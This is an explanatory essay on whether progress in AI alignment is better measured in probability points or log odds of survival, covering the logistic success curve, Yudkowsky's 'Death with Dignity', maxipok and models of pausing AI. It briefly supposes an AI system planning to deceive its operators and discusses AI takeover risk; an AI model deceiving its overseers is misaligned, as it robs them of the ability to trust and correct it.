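# Probability points or log odds: two ways to measure the value of alignment progress

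## Survival odds and the logistic success curve

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the aims that people intend, and to keep them doing so as they become more capable than people. Some researchers think a failure with very capable systems could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control over its future. They often state the probability of such an outcome as P(doom). The survival probability, p, is the chance that humanity avoids both outcomes, so someone whose P(doom) is 90% has a p of 10%.

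On this view, alignment work is worth doing largely because it raises p. A funder choosing between two projects therefore needs a way to compare increases in p, and the obvious way is subtraction. Increases from 10% to 11% and from 60% to 61% are each one probability point.

Subtraction gives an odd-looking answer when p starts very low. Suppose a research programme raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%. Humanity is now twice as likely to survive, yet the programme has added only a tenth of a percentage point, the same as a rise from 50% to 50.1%. Whether that is a large or negligible achievement depends on the scale. The main rival to probability points is log odds, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed as the unit for alignment work in his 2022 post "Death with Dignity". In log odds, the rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is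 almost exactly as large as a rise from 50% to 67%.

### Odds, log odds and bits

If p is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are p/(1 − p), the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. At a survival probability of 10%, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. At 50% they are 1 to 1, and at 90% they are 9 to 1. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

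Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Even odds are 0 bits, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Log odds are positive when an outcome is more likely than not and negative when it is less likely than not.

A 10% chance of survival has odds of 1/9 and log odds of log₂(1/9) ≈ −3.17 bits. Adding one bit raises the log odds to −2.17 and doubles the odds to 2/9. The probability of survival is then (2/9)/(1 + 2/9) = 2/11, or about 18.2%.

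The answer is 18.2% rather than 20% because the bit doubles the odds, not the probability. The difference is small when the baseline (the survival probability before the work in question) is low. At 50% it is large, because doubling the probability would mean certain survival, while doubling the odds gives 2 to 1, or 66.7%. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Adam Howes (2020) tried a scale for extinction risk on which each halving of the probability is one step, and found that it is close to log odds below 50%. His scale ends at certain extinction, while log odds spread out probabilities near both 0% and 100%.

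One added bit does the following:

| Baseline | Log odds at baseline | After one added bit | Gain in probability points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 bits | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 bits | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | −3.17 bits | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 bits | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | +3.17 bits | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | +6.63 bits | 99.5% | 0.5 |

One bit doubles the odds of survival. At the top of the table, this roughly doubles the chance of survival, and at the bottom it roughly halves the chance of doom, from 1% to 0.5%. Both changes are small in probability points.

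Adding bits one at a time shows the bunching at the ends. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online collection of mathematical explanations, starts at 50% and adds five bits in turn, which gives 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The probabilities get closer to 100% without reaching it, while the log odds rise evenly from 0 to 5 bits. The page also compares two changes of about one probability point. Going from one in a million to 1% takes about 13.3 bits, while going from 10% to 11% takes about 0.15 bits.

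Arbital uses log odds to measure how much evidence changes someone's belief about a fact that is already settled, whereas here they measure how much alignment work changes the chance of survival itself. A researcher who learns that alignment is easier than she feared will raise her estimate of p, perhaps by several bits, even though nobody has made humanity safer.

In this debate, a survival probability is the chance of getting through the entire period of danger, not the chance of surviving a given year. Howes shows that this distinction changes the value of halving a risk. Halving a one-off extinction probability from 50% to 25% raises the chance of survival by 25 percentage points, while halving it from 1% to 0.5% raises it by half a point. But if those figures are annual risks that stay constant until extinction, the expected survival time is one divided by the risk, so halving 50% adds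 two years and halving 1% adds a hundred.

### How many points a bit buys

For small steps there is a simple rule. Write L for the log odds with the natural logarithm, so that L = ln p − ln(1 − p). The slope of L with respect to p is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(p(1 − p)). Turn it over and the result is:

gain in p ≈ p(1 − p) × gain in natural log odds

One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, in natural units, so converting a small gain in bits to probability also requires multiplying by 0.693. A tenth of a bit at a baseline of 50% is worth 0.25 × 0.0693, or about 1.7 points. At 1% it is worth about 0.07 points, and at 0.1% about 0.007. These values differ because of the factor p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls symmetrically on either side. A small step in log odds at 10% therefore adds as many points as an equal step at 90%.

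The rule holds only for small steps, because p(1 − p) changes as p moves. At 0.1%, it gives a gain of 0.07 points for a whole bit, while the true gain is 0.1. One bit doubles the odds, which takes p to 2p/(1 + p), so the exact gain is p(1 − p)/(1 + p). This gain peaks at p = √2 − 1, about 41%, where one bit adds 17.2 points and raises survival from 41.4% to 58.6%. The peak is below 50% because a full bit adds the most when its start and end points are equally far from 50%.

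### The logistic success curve

Any probability can be converted to log odds without assuming anything about the world. The logistic success curve adds a claim about the world, that progress on a hard project moves the log odds of success at a steady rate. Plotted against progress, the log odds then form a straight line, while the probability follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again as it nears 1. The probability is p = 1/(1 + 2^(−b)), where b is the log odds in bits.

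If the probability of survival starts at 0.1% and each stage of a project adds one bit of log odds, the probability is 3.1% after five stages and 50.6% after ten. The first five stages add three percentage points and the next five add more than 47, although by assumption each stage makes the same amount of progress.

Yudkowsky applied the idea in a 2017 dialogue about computer security, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a start-up that has raised a hundred million dollars to build "merchant drones", which fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Mr. Topaz, the head of the company, sees no need to think about security until he has a prototype and a small pilot market, and he finds it a little silly to suggest that somebody might trick the drones into handing out money. Coral, a security expert, thinks the project can't be saved. In Coral's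 view, a system this novel, exposed to people trying to cheat it, needs someone near the top of the company from the beginning who has what the dialogue calls security mindset, a rare skill at finding the unstated assumptions that a system's safety depends on.

Amber asks Coral to help anyway, arguing that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable in expectation. Coral replies that success probabilities often follow a logistic curve, on which distances are "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". She guesses that the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1. Some tactful advice might make success five times as likely and bring the odds to 200,000 to 1, but she points out that in percentages this is a move from 0.0% to 0.0%.

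The fivefold improvement in the odds that Coral thinks she could deliver adds 2.3 bits. Getting from a million to one against up to Amber's 10% would take 16.8 bits, so the improvement Amber took to be modest is more than seven times as large. Coral also describes a project with better foundations and a 15% chance of success, and says it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80% there. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that project's chance from 15% to about 47%.

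In this conversation, the curve describes how effort changes the chance of success. It also supports the advice to triage, which means giving up on what cannot be saved and spending the effort where the curve is steep. That advice values work by the probability it adds. Coral describes the change in the drone project's odds but judges it worthless because the percentage does not noticeably change. Five years later, in "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky measured value in odds instead.

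The dialogue offers little evidence for the curve. Coral says only that there is "often" such a curve, and her figures are illustrations. The mathematics also doesn't single out the logistic curve among similar S-shaped curves. Howes asks why statisticians use log odds when other functions also map the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, and concludes that the reason is mostly convenience. He cites the statistician Paul Allison's point that convenience is not evidence that the function is realistic. Howes was looking for a scale on which each step would deserve the same spending, and he ended up unsure whether the search made sense.

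Still, people now commonly use the curve to say where they think humanity stands. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it to disagree with Yudkowsky in *Success without dignity*. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of existential AI safety hardly grows and produces no surprising insights, and he writes that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". He concludes that now is a time when extra effort counts most. In the table, a bit is worth about eight percentage points at a 10% baseline and more at somewhat higher baselines.

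### Hard, intermediate and easy worlds

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about how difficult alignment is, which nobody has yet established. We can treat the possible answers as different worlds, any of which might be the actual one. The chance of survival might be 0.1% in a hard world, about 50% in an intermediate world, and 99% in an easy world.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) makes a similar division. In its optimistic scenarios, existing training techniques are already largely sufficient. In its intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In its pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem". Its "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the company would put its effort into safety research and into halting AI progress in the meantime, is a closer match to a hard world as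 defined above, because a hard world leaves a small chance of survival that work can increase. If survival is impossible, p is 0, the log odds are minus infinity, and no finite number of bits makes any difference.

*Senses of alignment by default* divides the range more finely, into five positions. In the first three, alignment is easy, either because misalignment is close to impossible, because commercial incentives prevent it, or because those incentives and ordinary levels of concern are together enough to prevent it. The fourth is "tractable alignment", where special effort is necessary and feasible, and the fifth is "intractable alignment", where catastrophe is likely unless governments radically curtail AI development.

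Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty running from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" (the Moon programme) and "P vs. NP" (an unsolved problem in mathematics) to "impossible". A 2026 post, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, tries to calibrate the scale in person-years. It estimates that making steam engines safe took roughly 15,000 to 30,000, rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million, and AI safety has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. AI models produced these estimates and disagreed widely on the AI safety figure, so the numbers are rough at best. The post guesses that alignment is harder than steam engine safety and probably easier than Apollo, and that perhaps 10% to 20% of the work is done.

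It also predicts that the work will probably not be finished in time. How hard a world is therefore depends on more than the difficulty of the problem. Even a moderately difficult problem can make survival very unlikely if there are too few years and researchers to solve it, and p reflects all of these factors.

Nobody knows which world is actual, so a person's overall survival probability is the average of p over the worlds she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose she assigns a 25% probability to a hard world where p is 0.1%, 50% to an intermediate world where p is 50%, and 25% to an easy world where p is 99%. Her overall survival probability is 49.8%, or almost exactly 0 bits in log odds.

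Log odds do not average in the same way. The average of her three log odds, with the same weights, is −0.83 bits, which corresponds to a survival probability of 36%. If a piece of work added one bit in each of her worlds, her overall survival probability would rise from 49.8% to 58.3%, an overall gain of only half a bit.

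## Measuring alignment work in probability points

The usual argument for probability points starts from expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If a future in which humanity survives has value V and doom has value zero, the expected value of humanity's prospects is pV, where p is the probability of survival. Work that raises this probability from p to p′ adds (p′ − p)V, so its value depends on the size of the increase and not on the starting probability.

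### The premises behind pV

The argument depends on people ranking their options by expected value, and the standard defence of doing so is expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the gamble with the highest average utility. Most people would rather have a million dollars for certain than an even chance of two million, and the theory accounts for this risk aversion by giving the second million less utility than the first.

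Survival and doom are only two outcomes, though, so they have only two utilities. Expected utility is U(doom) + p × [U(survival) − U(doom)], which is linear in p, the probability of survival, whatever those utilities are. Someone who dreads extinction more assigns a lower U(doom), which makes every probability point more valuable to her but leaves the points equal to each other. Setting U(doom) to zero loses nothing, because the utility scale has no natural zero.

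People don't value all probability points equally. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, describe a "certainty effect", in which people value cutting their risk of death from 0.1 to zero more than cutting it from 0.3 to 0.2. Under expected utility theory, this is a mistake unless something other than the probability differs between the two cases.

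The formula also uses a single value, V, for every future in which humanity survives. Those futures could differ enormously in value, so V is their average. This is fine as long as the average doesn't change with p. It will change if the reasons for pessimism about AI are also reasons to expect a less valuable future, or if raising p means giving up some of what makes the future valuable.

### Maxipok

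The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this line of thought into a rule. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts his argument in "Astronomical Waste" that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a risk-neutral person who wants to maximise total welfare. He later proposed maxipok, the rule that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so an OK outcome is close to what survival means here.

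If all OK outcomes have the same value V, the option with the highest p also has the highest pV, so we don't have to estimate V. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that the rule of maximizing p assumes what they call Dichotomy, the claim that possible futures cluster at two extremes, near-best and near-worthless. They object that futures may not cluster this way.

To illustrate the problem, Forethought's edition of the essay describes a strong world government that would cut extinction risk from 1% to 0% but lock in authoritarian control, lowering the value V of all future civilisation by, say, 5%. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though its expected value is 0.95V, compared with 0.99V without it.

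The answer depends on the example's 99% baseline. If survival instead starts at 10%, and the same government still adds one point and reduces V by 5%, expected value rises from 0.1V to 0.11 × 0.95V, or 0.1045V, so the bargain is worth taking. The same is true at any baseline below 19%.

### Microdooms and the price of 0.01%

A point is too coarse a unit for one person's career, so some people in AI safety count in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of doom, and someone who raises p by a ten-thousandth of a point has averted one. Suppose the field's total reduction in risk grows with the logarithm of its size, from nothing with one person to 20 points with 100,000 people. Adding one person to a field of 350 then averts about 50 microdooms, while adding one to a field of 10,000 averts fewer than two. These figures are proportional to the assumed 20 points, which can't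 be right for anyone whose P(doom) is below 20%.

Cost estimates often use a larger unit, a cut in existential risk of 0.01 percentage points, which equals a hundred microdooms. In a 2021 discussion among people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, several suggested paying between $100 million and $1 billion for such a cut. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by that much saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Those prices come to between $125 and $1,250 per life, not counting people born later.

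Probability points let people compare projects even if they disagree about the size of the future. One person may expect 10²⁰ future people and another 10⁴⁰, but that number multiplies the value of every project equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A gain in probability points also doesn't show the starting probability of survival, p. Raising p by 0.01 percentage points adds about 0.14 bits of log odds if p starts at 0.1% and about 0.0006 bits if it starts at 50%, but a cost estimate in probability points treats the two gains as equal.

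Disagreement about how long the danger lasts is harder to set aside, because microdooms measure changes in the total risk. Suppose a project cuts the risk of extinction over the next decade by 0.01 percentage points. If humanity is certain to survive after that, the project averts 100 microdooms. If humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving later dangers, the project averts 10.

### Whether survival has a fixed value

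Later dangers can reverse the ranking of two projects. In Howes's comparison, halving a 50% risk does fifty times as much good as halving a 1% risk if both risks are one-off, but only a fiftieth as much if both recur every year and the halving lasts. Halving an annual risk of q adds 1/q expected years, so the gain is larger when the risk is already small. A civilisation that cuts its annual risk from 50% to 25% still has little time left. Howes doubted that the annual version fitted his original question, which was about a single event.

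In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the same problem over many centuries. In his Simple Model, which he takes from Toby Ord, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

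Surviving this century is therefore worth v/r, which is this century's v plus the expected value of everything after it. In the Simple Model, v/r replaces V, and it shrinks as r grows. A one-point cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when r is 2% and only 0.05v when r is 20%. Thorstad argues that believing existential risk is high undermines the belief that reducing it has astronomical value, though many people hold both beliefs.

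In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv whatever r is, so going from 20% to 10% is worth as much as going from 2% to 1%. This partly supports log odds, since one bit roughly halves the chance of doom in a fairly safe world. One bit is worth 0.49v at a risk of 2% and 0.44v at a risk of 20%. The support disappears in hard worlds, because at a risk of 99.9% one bit removes only a thousandth of the risk and is worth 0.001v.

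Thorstad tests whether several changes to the model support the pessimist's case. One is that future centuries might be worth more than this one, because they hold more people or better lives. This growth makes cutting risk more valuable for both the pessimist and the optimist, but far more so for the optimist. If value grows linearly, a 10% proportional cut in this century's risk is worth 50v at the optimist's r of 0.2% and 0.5v at the pessimist's r of 20%. If it grows quadratically, the figures are 49,950v and 4.5v.

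Another change is to assume that today's work lowers the risk in every future century. Cutting the risk by a fraction f is then worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. Howes's result is the same formula with f = 1/2 and years instead of centuries. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, in every future century is worth five-ninths of the value of one century.

Pessimists about risk can still hold that reducing it is very valuable if they accept the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. Surviving this century is then worth a thousand centuries, and a point is worth 10v. If the risk stayed at 20%, these values would be five centuries and 0.05v. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is not well supported.

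People who debate alignment often assume something like this. They treat the arrival of very capable AI as the main danger, and many expect aligned AI to help with the other dangers. If they are right, V is large and about the same whether p is 1% or 60%, and each probability point again has about the same value.

Whether a pessimist can say this depends on why she is pessimistic. If she thinks alignment is a difficult technical problem, her low p is little evidence about the centuries after a success. But if she thinks governments and companies handle dangerous technology badly in general, she should expect more catastrophes even if alignment succeeds, and each point is worth less to her.

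### When the surviving future pays

The formula pV also leaves out what we give up to do the work. Suppose that raising the survival probability from p to p′ reduces the value of a surviving future by a fraction c, through delay, lost benefits or worse institutions. The work is worth doing when p′(1 − c) > p, or c < 1 − p/p′, so only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% justifies giving up as much as half the value of the future, while going from 50% to 50.1% justifies giving up only about 0.2%.

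The same point, bought at different baselines, justifies these prices:

| Baseline | After one added point | Gain in expected value before the cost | Largest share of the future worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.01V | 90.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.01V | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.01V | 9.1% |
| 50% | 51% | 0.01V | 2.0% |
| 90% | 91% | 0.01V | 1.1% |

This is still ordinary expected value. The expected loss is p′cV, which is small when p′ is small, because the loss occurs only if there is a future. A pessimist can therefore offer half the future and expect to lose little.

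The logarithm of p, the probability of avoiding doom, is the scale that fits decisions about what share of the future to give up to raise p. It is almost the same as log odds when p is small and very different when p is large. Adding one bit of log odds, which doubles the odds, justifies giving up a share of (1 − p)/2, or half the chance of doom. That share is about 50% at a baseline of 0.1%, 25% at a baseline of 50%, and 0.5% at a baseline of 99%.

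Economists know the effect from decisions about personal safety. In a Russian roulette problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people value removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun more than removing one of four. Pratt and Zeckhauser say that a rational player should pay more to remove one of the four, because he would still have an even chance of dying, and money would be worth less to him if he died. If money is worth nothing to him once he is dead, the rule above gives exact figures. Going from four bullets to three raises his chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6 and justifies giving up a third of the value of his remaining life, while removing the only bullet justifies giving up a sixth.

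They call this the "dead-anyway" effect. It can lead someone with a fatal disease to rationally spend nearly all his wealth on a small chance of a cure, because the money is probably useless to him otherwise. But they don't think a government should spend public money on the same principle, because taxpayers have other uses for it.

The same distinction applies to alignment funding. A philanthropist who funds a research group could have bought malaria nets instead, and the nets would do some of their good before anyone learns how AI turns out. For that kind of spending, the points measure is roughly right even at a very low baseline, because the ratio rule is for costs that only survivors bear.

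Breyer and Felder, in *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), point out that the explanation depends on the absence of markets for annuities and life insurance, which would let people move wealth between the case where they live and the one where they die. Nobody can buy such cover against human extinction, since no one would be left to pay or collect a claim.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones models a society in which everyone gives up consumption now, before knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. In the model, people should keep spending until the pleasure they lose from the last dollar equals the reduction in extinction probability it buys, multiplied by the discounted value of their future lives. As in pV, a point is worth the same at any baseline. US government agencies value an average American life at about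 $10 million, so avoiding one point of mortality risk is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

With a 1% extinction risk and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. With a 0.5% risk, it is 8.3%. A higher risk justifies more spending even though each point is worth the same, because he assumes that money removes a share of the risk, so the same money removes more points when the risk is larger. In his baseline case, spending can eliminate at most half the risk, and one year's entire GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk.

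The assumption is a reasonable guess for the risks he considers, which go up to 2%. In a hard world, it would imply that enough spending could lower P(doom) from 99.9% to about 50%, but a world where money can do that is not hard in the sense used here. How much to spend on a hard world depends on how many points the money buys there, which the value of a point doesn't determine.

### The price of slowing AI

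Slowing AI development is the clearest example of a measure that leaves survivors worse off, because it postpones whatever good AI would have done. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out future generations and estimates this loss for people alive today. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

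The calculation depends only on average life-years, not on how they are distributed. A policy certain to kill 97% of people at once and give the other 3% their 1,400 years would therefore also pass, though very few people would accept it. Anyone who rejects that policy needs a reason to accept a 97% chance that everybody dies, since the average is the same.

The choice between launching now and never is also unrealistic, because most proposals are for delay. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies where AI is heading, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. With Bostrom's figures and a constant risk of death, a person alive today has about a 22% chance of dying during the ten extra years. Counting the years she would live while waiting, the delay is worth it for her if it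 raises p from 10% to more than 12%, or from 50% to more than 63%. At a baseline of 90%, no improvement is enough, because even certain survival wouldn't make up for the risk of dying first.

The threshold is much lower for someone who counts future generations, because ordinary deaths during a delay don't end humanity. She is mainly concerned with the background risk that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) that weighs this risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises p by more than 0.1% of its current value, which is 0.01 points at a baseline of 10% and 0.05 points at 50%.

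The same trade-off limits how much caution makes sense when p is high. If p is already 97%, no further safety work can justify giving up more than 3% of the future's value. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which also weighs the danger of launching against the dangers of waiting, concludes that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

Delay can also fail to raise p. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during an AI takeoff, a period of very rapid progress. It values them by how much they reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the moment-to-moment risks over a period. The chance of getting through the period is e raised to minus that sum. In the benchmark scenario, a month's pause at the start of the takeoff reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.12, whatever the baseline. If the pause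 also moves research computing power into safety work, it reduces cumulative hazard by 0.255 and multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.29.

The later a pause starts, the less it reduces risk, and a pause that starts at month 15.9 or later adds risk. By then the existing model is dangerous to keep running, and little of the hazard that new safety knowledge could prevent remains.

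## Measuring alignment work in log odds: "death with dignity"

When the probability of survival is very low, one person's work can hardly change it by a visible number of percentage points. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in his "Death with Dignity" post, published on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. Its title announced "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He proposed a unit that still shows progress when the probability is close to zero.

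Yudkowsky thought p was close to zero because nobody had a workable method for aligning very capable AI and nobody was likely to find one in time. Chris Olah, for example, studies what neural networks compute by examining their inner parts. At best, Yudkowsky wrote, this research would let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody would know what to do about it, and the managers would carry on because the warning was uncertain and rival projects were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

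### How low the baseline is

Yudkowsky gives no figure for p. He puts humanity "in the basement of the logistic success curve" and writes that doubling its chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He comes closest to a number when he describes an improvement, an alignment scheme whose chance of success would look "more like 0.1% than 0" to the last sane people.

Commenters disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant by 0%. One had no idea whether it stood for 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Another took it to mean a probability too low for anyone to say exactly how low, which would stay below 10% even after a lot of progress. In the same exchange, a commenter thought one in a billion was a crazy estimate and doubted that Yudkowsky believed it. This commenter thought one in 100,000 was also far too low, but found it believable as his view.

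These guesses all lie within about a tenth of a probability point of zero, but they are far apart in log odds. A probability of 0.1% is about −10 bits, one in 100,000 is −16.6 bits, and one in a billion is −29.9 bits. Yudkowsky could still define his unit without choosing between them, because doubling the probability adds almost exactly one bit at any of these baselines.

### What earns dignity

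The post gives several examples of dignity before defining it. Yudkowsky writes that if Olah had never existed, probably nobody would even try and fail to use methods like his on a dangerous system. It would be "a better look on our tombstone" if the managers had received a heroic warning and gone ahead for reasons that sounded sensible. It would also be better if people had worked hard to produce such a warning and failed because the newest system used a slightly different format than if nobody had tried. Similarly, he writes of MIRI that it would have been sadder to die wondering whether a serious effort was all that alignment needed.

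Yudkowsky measures dignity in "humanity's log odds of survival". For example, a project that doubles the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% adds one bit of dignity, even though both figures round to 0%.

With enough bits, humanity would survive. Yudkowsky accepts this but tells readers not to expect it. Starting from a 0.01% chance of survival, it would take 13.3 bits to reach even odds. He foresees a handful of projects that add a few bits each, followed by more bad news. Three bits would raise 0.01% to about 0.08%. The bad news would make the situation look worse, but he thinks a good forecaster would already have allowed for it. Her estimate of the chance of survival would be low partly because she expected trouble she couldn't name in advance.

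The examples fit this definition loosely. A look on a tombstone concerns how honourably humanity fails, while log odds measure its chance of success. An attempt that a change of format was always going to defeat had no actual chance, so it adds log odds only if it had some chance on the evidence available beforehand. Yudkowsky also jokes that anyone who helps humanity die with one more dignity point will personally die with a hundred, which hands out credit with no arithmetic behind it.

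People on LessWrong kept using the phrase in this looser way. When the book on AI risk that Yudkowsky wrote with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares became a *New York Times* bestseller in 2025, Samin thanked everyone who had contributed by telling them, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, that they had earned "a huge amount of dignity points".

### Why he wanted a new unit

Yudkowsky's most direct reason for the unit is motivation. People find it hard to keep working when even doubling humanity's chances leaves the percentage looking the same. They can obtain a bit of dignity, so he advises them to put their emotions into that and not into survival, which he thinks they probably won't see.

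Expected value can also motivate people at long odds. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, which credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that trying hard is still worth something like a planetary civilisation in expectation, even if humanity is probably doomed. Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% is still worth the 800,000 expected lives of the previous section, and the gain disappears only if someone rounds the probabilities to whole percentages. People who are motivated by 800,000 expected lives don't need log odds to keep going, but many people aren't, because the work will almost certainly save nobody, and Yudkowsky was writing for them.

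He also wanted to discourage desperate and unethical schemes. An imagined reader suggests lying to the public about how much hope remains, so that people stay calm and keep donating. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lied, nobody could rely on their word, and they could not organise others when a real opportunity came. He compares the lie to robbing a bank to give to the poor. Some people who try to reason about consequences, he says, count the money the poor receive but overlook the chance of getting caught, the damage to banking and the harm to their cause's reputation. He thinks they should stop calculating expected utility and ask which action is dignified, because they will reach the right answer faster. He also sees no sense in breaking one's ethics for a plan that won't save the world anyway.

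The restraint on desperate schemes comes from the ordinary meaning of the word "dignity" and from Yudkowsky's factual claim that such schemes usually do harm, not from log odds. He says that in a field this unforgiving, a plan that seems 40% likely to succeed has no chance in real life, and for related reasons he rejects the habit of assuming a more convenient world and planning for that. By his definition, a lie that really did raise the odds of survival would earn dignity. Log odds can even make a reckless scheme look more attractive. Raising p from 0.1% to 1% gains 0.9 percentage points, which may not seem worth a terrible act, but it also gains 3.3 bits, as much as going from 50% to 91%.

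His remaining reason is that people's ability to use a lucky surprise would depend on the work they had already done. He thinks humanity's only real hope is such a surprise, in which people turn out to be wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes alignment easier. He doesn't expect one, since an engineer who misunderstands rocketry usually gets an earlier explosion, not a better rocket. In a discussion published in November 2021, he had similarly said that preparing for an unknown miracle probably looks like trying to die with more dignity in the world one actually expects.

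Suppose p is 0.1% and a group of projects adds three bits, raising it to 0.8%. Then a surprise multiplies the odds of survival by 128, a gain of seven bits. With the projects, p is now 50.6%, compared with 11.4% without them. Work that was worth 0.7 points before the surprise is worth 39 points after it, provided that the surprise multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not anyone did the work.

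This is a good reason to do the work, but it is also an argument in probability points. If the surprise has a 1% chance of happening, the 39 points gained in that case add about 0.4 points to the projects' expected value. Anyone who averages p over all the worlds she thinks possible has already counted that gain.

### Where he still counts points

The post's first question is whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky answers, "Don't be ridiculous. How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" He then says something about his own life that is hard to reconcile with valuing log odds for their own sake.

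Yudkowsky writes that he fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and that he partly burned himself out doing it. He doesn't regret this, because he thinks effort matters more "when the logistic success curve seems relatively more sloped". By 2022 he was trying a little less hard and taking some time off.

A bit of progress at 50%, where the curve is steepest, adds about 167 times as many probability points as a bit at 0.1%. If Yudkowsky valued bits alone, one bit would have been worth the same sacrifice in either period, and he would have had no reason to call the earlier one more important. His easing off is weaker evidence by itself, since he was also tired and felt he had earned some rest. But he gives the curve's slope as his reason for fighting so hard earlier.

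He still gives bits some value in the same answer, adding that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity. The two statements fit together if people use probability points to decide how much of their lives to devote to the problem, and bits as a reason to do the next piece of work. He said much the same in the comments, where he compared dignity to a gambler's rule of staking only part of a bankroll, with the absolute probability of survival as the long-term aim.

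### What was a joke

The post ends with a reader asking whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" and calls it a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever became that desperate. He then tells the reader to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

This left many people unsure whether he meant any of it. One of his colleagues at MIRI answered in a long comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. According to the comment, only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The title was a joke because neither a high P(doom) nor a way of thinking about one's work is a strategy. It said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, in his usual colloquial style.

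According to the comment, the largest group among MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low, and MIRI would continue to act on that view. This was not much of a change. In 2014, a newspaper had reported that Soares put the chance of people building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. His estimate later rose above 10% for a time and then fell again. MIRI's researchers chose their own directions without needing approval from Yudkowsky or Soares, and nobody required them to share a P(doom) or to think in terms of dignity. The colleague denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, or that it would refuse to become more optimistic if things improved.

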